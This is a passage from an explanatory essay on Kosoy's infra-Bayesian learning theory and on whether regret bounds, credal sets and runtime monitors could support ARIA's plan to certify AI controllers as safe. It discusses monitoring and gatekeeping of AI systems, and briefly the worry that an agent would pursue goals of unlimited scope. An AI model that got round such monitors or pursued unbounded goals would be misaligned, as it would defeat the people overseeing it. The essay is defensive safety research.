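The other problem, learning in a robust Markov decision process, is closer to what a robot faces. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, but in a robust one they determine only a credal set. A household robot might know the probabilities for its own movements but have only a credal set for what people nearby will do, especially if they react to what it did earlier. The robot learns over many episodes of H steps each.

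Tian, Wang and colleagues had studied this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) as a game against opponents whose moves the learner can't see. They showed that it is statistically hard to compete with the best response in hindsight. They instead measured regret against the game's minimax value, a benchmark of the same kind as Kosoy's maximin value, and proved a bound of order T^(2/3) over T episodes. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound to order √T. Over a million episodes, this lowers it from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

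Factors other than the number of episodes, T, strongly affect which bound is smaller. With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithms, the older bound is H²(SAT²)^(1/3) and the newer one is H√(S³AT). The extra factor of H in the older bound reflects a difference in how the two papers scale rewards. Without it, and if the hidden constants are similar, the newer bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions.

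The proof relies on incomplete hypotheses. The class of all robust Markov decision processes is too large for the market estimator, so Appel and Kosoy replaced each process with a simpler surrogate. The surrogate recommends one action in each state, sets a minimum for one average if the agent takes that action, and predicts nothing about the other actions. It is true whenever the original is, and an agent with low regret on the surrogate also has low regret on the original.

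In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues have since reached the same rate against a more demanding benchmark, which considers only what the opponent did in each state. If the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark is the best the learner could have done in hindsight. They describe their result as the first worst-case bound of this order, although Appel and Kosoy proved one for the maximin value in 2025, at least for episodes with a common starting point.

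### What the regret theory leaves open

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on regret, but it doesn't match the upper one. Together, the bounds determine whether an agent can learn a class, meaning that its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. This is possible if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. The speed of learning is less certain. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the lowest possible regret is somewhere between order T^(1/2) and order T^(3/4), ignoring estimation error. At a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

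The algorithm for robust Markov decision processes is also not computationally efficient, and the computation for each episode could take far too long to be practical. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could also have regret of order √T. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues isn't efficient either, and they left the same question open for their benchmark.

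*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T for a special case of bandits, where the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. The idea is easier to see in a simpler version with regret of order T^(2/3), which keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arms and average outcomes known to be possible. For a block of rounds, the learner plays the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. If that arm and its average outcome fall outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner needs few of them.

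Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight generalizations of this case are NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for any of them would also give fast algorithms for a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For those cases, at least, a different algorithm would probably be slow too.

### Predictions that leave options open

The regret theory measures success by reward. *Ambiguous Online Learning* has no rewards or actions, and asks how well a learner can work out what is possible. On each round the learner sees a situation x and names a set α of outcomes. It then sees the actual outcome y. A hypothesis h assigns to each situation a set h(x) of allowed outcomes, and one hypothesis, h*, is true. The prediction succeeds if:

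y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

In other words, it must include what happened and exclude anything that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy calls breaking the first requirement an overconfidence mistake and breaking the second an underconfidence mistake.

Her example is a car that obeys the laws of physics and has an unpredictable driver. A learner that predicts a parked car will stay put makes an overconfidence mistake if the driver pulls away. A learner that allows for the car being a kilometre away one second later makes an underconfidence mistake, whatever the driver does. The learner doesn't need to list everything the car can do. If the driver never reverses, the rule doesn't penalize the learner for never learning how the car reverses.

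The problem is hard because the learner is shown where the car went but not where it could have gone, so no observation reveals a mistake that is only underconfidence.

Kosoy proved that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the hypothesis class. In classical online learning, only the first and third cases occur.

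The COLT version of *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) uses two quantities to state which pattern applies. The Littlestone dimension, a standard measure, is here the number of mistakes an adversary can force if the learner sees the whole set h*(x) after each round. Kosoy's ambiguous Littlestone dimension is the number an adversary can force if the learner sees only the actual outcome. If both dimensions are finite, mistakes stay below a constant. If only the ambiguous dimension is infinite, mistakes grow as √N, and if both are infinite, mistakes grow as N.

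One of Kosoy's examples shows where the square root comes from. The situations are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every outcome is 0 or 1. The outcome is always 1 at one secret number and can be either at any other. A learner that saw the whole set of possible outcomes after each round could make only one mistake by predicting {0, 1} until the secret number came up. A learner that sees only the outcome can rule out a number when it sees a 0, but it can't tell from a 1 whether the number is the secret one.

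Suppose there are 10,000 rounds. If the learner always predicts {0, 1}, an adversary can show it the secret number every time, and it makes 10,000 underconfidence mistakes. If it instead predicts {1} for any number it hasn't yet seen with outcome 0, the adversary can show it a new number with outcome 0 every time, and it makes 10,000 overconfidence mistakes.

The learner can compromise by predicting {0, 1} the first 100 times a number comes up, and {1} after that if every outcome for that number has been 1. It then makes underconfidence mistakes only at the secret number, and at most 100 of them. It can make an overconfidence mistake at any other number, but only after that number has come up 100 times, and only once, because the 0 shows that the number isn't the secret one. Fewer than 100 numbers can come up more than 100 times in 10,000 rounds, so the learner makes fewer than 200 mistakes.

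No fixed strategy can do much better. The adversary can show a number up to 100 times, giving the outcome 1 until the learner predicts {1}. It then gives 0 and moves on to a new number. If the learner always switches to {1} within 100 showings, it makes one overconfidence mistake per number, or 100 over 100 numbers. If it predicts {0, 1} all 100 times for some number, that may be the secret number, and then it has made 100 underconfidence mistakes.

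Kosoy's algorithm for the √N case applies the same compromise to hypotheses in general. It gives a weight to every hypothesis that still fits the data, and raises that weight whenever the learner's latest prediction was underconfident according to the hypothesis. It includes an outcome in its prediction only if the hypotheses that allow it together hold nearly all the weight. In the example, each new 1 at a number adds weight to the hypothesis that this is the secret number, until the learner predicts {1} there.

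These results require a hypothesis that is true without exception, so a single faulty sensor reading could break the guarantee. Kosoy reports that the classical methods for dropping this requirement do not seem to work here. She leaves for later a version whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, which would bring the theory closer to infra-Bayesianism.

### Predictors that are fast enough to run

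In 2026 Kosoy took up computational efficiency in a simpler setting, with three papers on predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The predictor takes no actions, and the sequence follows a pattern exactly. All three papers acknowledge ARIA's support without naming a grant, and they appeared after the original call's funding was due to end. AI models wrote most of the text of the first and third papers, apart from the introductions, and filled in details of proofs from Kosoy's notes. Kosoy reviewed the results.

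In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) wanted predictors that run quickly, have proven mistake bounds, and eventually predict a wide range of patterns almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and deep learning has few strong proven bounds. Some fast methods have bounds, but often the only exact patterns they can master are repeating cycles. To measure how complex a pattern is, Kosoy turned to stringology, the study of algorithms for strings of symbols.

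One of her examples is the Thue-Morse sequence. It starts with 0, and each step appends a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. The sequence never settles into a cycle, but a simple rule determines each symbol. With positions counted from 0, the symbol is 1 if the position written in binary has an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it has an even number. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two 1s, so the symbol there is 0. A machine that reads the position's binary digits needs only two states, one for odd and one for even.

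The number of states, m, measures complexity. For a machine that reads positions in base k from left to right, Kosoy's first algorithm makes O(km log(m+1)(log n)²) mistakes on n symbols. For the Thue-Morse sequence, k and m are both 2, so the number of mistakes grows no faster than (log n)². However, the algorithm needs the base in advance, and real data rarely have an obvious one.

Her other algorithm avoids this by using LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s. LZ77 cuts a sequence into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier place that matches the current piece so far and predicts the symbol that most often came next. Once the actual symbol appears, it discards the places where a different symbol came next. A wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining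 places, so in a sequence of n symbols the algorithm makes at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes on each piece. If LZ77 cuts a million symbols into 40 pieces, the algorithm makes at most about 840 mistakes. It works directly on the compressed history, so it also needs little memory when the sequence compresses well.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extended the work to interleaved patterns, like cards dealt from several decks in turn. Such patterns arise when the machine reads the digits of the position from right to left, and Kosoy found an algorithm that makes O(km log(km) log n) mistakes on them. She also defined a broader measure that doesn't depend on a base. It counts the individual symbols and copying rules needed to determine the whole sequence, where a copying rule makes the symbols at one set of evenly spaced positions match those at another. If the count is m, a polynomial-time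 predictor makes O(m log n) mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful bound on its memory.

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, recovered a memory bound by allowing fewer patterns. The interleaving has to happen in layers, and every step in a layer must combine the same number of strands, chosen from a fixed list. Mistakes and memory then grow roughly in proportion to complexity. The memory bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a million symbols, this factor is about 22 if the list contains only the number 2, and about 12,000 if it contains 2, 3 and 4. Kosoy leaves open whether a predictor could handle the broader class of patterns with as little memory.

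## Could these results support a safety guarantee for a real AI system?

The credal set is the simplest part of Kosoy's work and the part that best fits ARIA's plan. If the world model is a credal set, a controller that is safe under every distribution in the set is also safe in the world, provided the set contains the true distribution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that world models over-approximate reality where feasible, allowing for more than can really happen.

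Suppose a model of an electricity grid puts the probability that a controller causes a blackout in the next day between 0.1% and 0.4%. A verifier can certify that the risk is below 0.5%, because even the worst case is 0.4%. It can't certify that the risk is below 0.3%, although the true risk may be only 0.2%. An engineer who used the midpoint, 0.25%, would approve the controller under the 0.3% limit, and would be wrong if the true risk were 0.4%.

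If the modellers widen the range to between 0.1% and 0.6%, they are more likely to have included the truth, but they lose the 0.5% certificate. If the true risk is 0.7%, neither range includes it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 0.01% chance of error each hour, that probability is at least 99.76% over a day. The remaining 0.24% could bring the risk of a blackout to 0.64%, over the limit. Over a year, the lower bound is only 42%.

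Sets are especially useful for modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of ways each person might behave and checking the system against all of them, and cite Kosoy's work as part of the mathematics for this.

Infra-Bayesianism was central to an early draft of the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In it, Dalrymple (writing as davidad) proposed that AI systems help people build a large infra-Bayesian world model and check policies against it. He explained that by "infra-Bayesian" he mostly meant credal sets, which researchers had rediscovered many times under different names. The plan therefore needs an idea that Kosoy shares with earlier writers on imprecise probability, but it doesn't obviously need the update rule and regret bounds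 that she and Appel added.

A commenter who restated the plan pointed out that it depends heavily on which possibilities the set includes. The set must include enough bad ones that a dangerous policy fails in at least one. But if it includes every accident that physics allows, however improbable, no useful policy will pass.

### Why a regret bound is not a certificate

A certificate covers a particular deployment, such as the next day on the grid, whereas a regret bound limits a learner's total loss over many rounds. Suppose a controller makes a million decisions, each failure adds 1 to its loss, and a theorem caps its regret at 1,000. That averages to at most one failure per thousand decisions, but all 1,000 could come at the start. The theorem is therefore of little use to an operator who wants to know whether the controller is safe to switch on tomorrow.

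Regret also measures performance against the best available guarantee, which may be poor. If no policy can guarantee a failure rate below 2%, a controller that fails 2% of the time has zero regret, but a verifier would reject it under a 0.5% limit.

Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm, E2D, keeps track of which hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, and a true hypothesis is very likely to remain among them. A verifier could check a controller against every distribution that the remaining hypotheses allow, then issue a certificate for the next day. Early in learning, the hypotheses would probably allow too wide a range of distributions for the certificate to be useful. Appel and Kosoy used them only to choose actions.

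The results might also be useful for monitoring. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA wanted tools that check, while a system is running, whether new observations are consistent with the world model. E2D's rule for discarding a hypothesis is a test of this kind, and it has a proven error limit. The test could warn operators that a certificate no longer applies, though the warning might come after harm has occurred.

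### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked on a bound for single actions, which is closer to what a gatekeeper needs. They consider several theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one, so it is safer to use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. Some theories are more plausible than others, so they use Bayesian weights to decide which ones to take seriously.

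The proof relies on the true theory being unlikely to lose nearly all of its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its starting value. If the true theory starts with at least 10% of the total weight and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that it always keeps at least 0.5% of the total. In a simplified version of the method, a guardrail uses the worst prediction from any theory with at least that much weight. If those theories put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, the guardrail treats the risk as 2% and blocks the action.

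Taking the worst case over a set of theories is close to what an infra-Bayesian agent does, but here each theory is complete, and one of them must be true. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when none of them is. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When there have been 12 more heads than tails, the agent is 130 to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the lead switches between heads and tails, its beliefs swing back and forth forever.

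An infra-Bayesian could use the true hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. A bound on the harm from a single action would be closer to what ARIA wanted than either existing result if it required only a true partial hypothesis like this one. Such a bound would still need a definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

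Regret bounds do not protect against traps, such as a switch on the grid that may burn out an irreplaceable transformer. A learner that tries the switch on the first day and loses the transformer does worse every day afterwards than if it had left the switch alone, so its average daily regret never shrinks to zero.

Appel and Kosoy's theorems only cover problems without such traps. A bandit has no lasting state to damage, and the decision processes they study restart with every episode. Engineers can restart a simulator after each episode, but then the guarantee depends on whether the simulator includes the trap.

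Starting with a cautious set of hypotheses can help. In the "trap bandit" experiments of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), infra-Bayesian agents avoided catastrophe when the prior was badly wrong, but had higher regret when the world was fairly safe. This trade-off is sensible for a power station. However, the designers have to anticipate the danger, because an agent can't learn to avoid a fatal mistake by trial and error.

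Kosoy hopes to deal with traps through a theory of metacognitive agents, which can reason about their own reasoning. The theory would extend reinforcement learning and is meant to cover logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that an agent could in principle work out by calculation. In her funding appeal, which raised no money, Kosoy described the theory as a current focus of research.

### The missing specification and modelling language

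The regret theorems take a reward as given and don't show whether it captures safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reward functions typically can't express some of the specifications they want, including ones about what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. One such specification is Dalrymple's example for the grid controller, which compares the controller's effects with those of doing nothing.

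The project also did not produce the modelling language that TA1.1 was meant to define. ARIA wants a language that can describe continuous and even infinite-dimensional systems, and combine models that different experts have written. Appel and Kosoy's bound for decision processes grows with the number of states, so it is not useful for a system with infinitely many. Credal sets may be part of the language, but the rest will have to come from other work.

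### Kosoy's own route to a guarantee

ARIA's verifier would check a controller against a specification that people had written and agreed on. Kosoy has a different long-term candidate, physicalist superimitation, in which the AI infers its user's goals and pursues them. The guarantee would be a theorem that the AI infers the right goals. People wouldn't have to write a complete definition of harm, but the AI would need a precise account of what a user is and what it means to share that user's goals.

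*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed a basis for such an account. Most theories of agents define an agent's goals in terms of its own actions and observations, so it is hard to say when two agents with different sensors have the same goals. A physicalist agent's goals are instead about which computations the universe runs, wherever they happen. Someone's experience of eating breakfast would count as one of these computations.

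In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) illustrates the idea with 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if something in it depends on the answer, such as a calculator's display or the number of objects in a grid of seven rows and nine columns. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations run under a given hypothesis about physics and mathematics. All physicalist agents have goals about the same facts, so it is easy to define when an AI and a person want the same thing.

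The original theory implied the monotonicity principle, which says that an agent must act as if nothing that happens has negative value. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (Matolcsi, 2023) explains why with the example of an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The theory treats two identical experiences as no better or worse than one. The agent also assumes the worst about anything it can't observe, so it supposes that identical torture is already happening somewhere, perhaps inside quarks. Torturing one more person then adds nothing bad, and the ice cream is new and good, so the agent creates and tortures the person.

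Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow any computation to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties, but Kosoy didn't know whether those properties were necessary. Matolcsi thought the problem was a sign of a deeper weakness in assuming the worst about everything unknown.

Ogren removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original version always leaves open the possibility that every computation is running. Ogren's version starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis about the universe permits, and adds only what consistency requires. The agent no longer has to suppose that the torture is already happening, so it can count new torture as bad. Ogren proved that the new transform always gives a valid hypothesis and that applying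 it again doesn't change the result. These results repair the framework, but they don't show that an AI could identify a real user or infer their goals.

Davidad considered infra-Bayesian physicalism for his own plan and rejected it. He thought it was philosophically promising and probably necessary for a full solution to alignment. But for a temporary system that only had to prevent catastrophe, he expected policies based on it to fail conservative safety tests, because an agent following them would understand its own situation and pursue goals of unlimited scope. He preferred a fixed boundary between the AI and its environment, which he also expected to need less computation.

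### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Every version of ARIA's plan needs a world model that contains the truth. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to build one from. Even with such rules, he wrote, a prover would need far better data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, wanted formal verification included in a portfolio of approaches, but thought that many papers on it substantially overclaim.

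Dalrymple and colleagues had answered a similar objection a few months before Dickson wrote. They pointed out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which is where credal sets help most. A set can cover many possible starting conditions, although the certificate becomes weaker as the set grows. They also argued that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that no person can audit. Finally, they replied that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but it doesn't show that the resulting proof would cover enough to be worth the effort.

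The specification determines how much of the world a model must cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with proofs of narrow properties, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that a new drug is harmless would require a detailed model of the human body. A sceptical reviewer of the plan doubted that anyone could use it to build and run a provably safe robot factory, a task the reviewer considered about the least a useful AI must be able to do.

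### Prototypes, deep learning and time

The plan's supporters expected small demonstrations by now. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie published a roadmap that scheduled a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" for the third quarter of that year, followed by models of electricity grids. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what the Super Mario item meant, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another commenter suggested that it meant testing the gatekeeper in a video game, and later found that an ARIA funding call had proposed prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

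The idea makes sense on one reading. A model of the game could give probabilities for some events and only a set of possible moves for each enemy, and a verifier could check that a player survives whatever the enemies do. But in a later review, one of the post's two authors said the complete lack of prototypes was their main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. Someone should already have built the demonstration if it was easy, and supporters needed to know if it was hard. The trap bandit experiments now show infra-Bayesian agents working in a toy problem, but they don't test a verifier or a world model that people can audit.

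The lack of a theory of deep learning matters a great deal for the regret bounds, because they apply to particular algorithms that nobody uses to train frontier models. It matters less for credal sets. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI to reason in any particular way, so a verifier could check a neural network against a set-valued model even if the network had never learned to use one. But large networks are hard to check. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but checks on reinforcement learning agents still worked only in simple environments.

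The critic who complained about prototypes also thought the plan would probably not be ready in time. Kosoy told Petillo that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long supported her work, had moved towards policy because it thought there was too little time to develop the theory. She answered that policy can only provide more time, and that people will still need a theory to make use of it. That argument was easier to accept when she expected dangerous AI to be decades away.

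Faster AI progress also helps the theorists, since AI models have already filled in details of proofs for Kosoy's 2026 papers. ARIA is counting on large numbers of AI agents to write the proofs, and expects people to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. The most important assumption is that the world model contains the truth, which faster proving can't verify.
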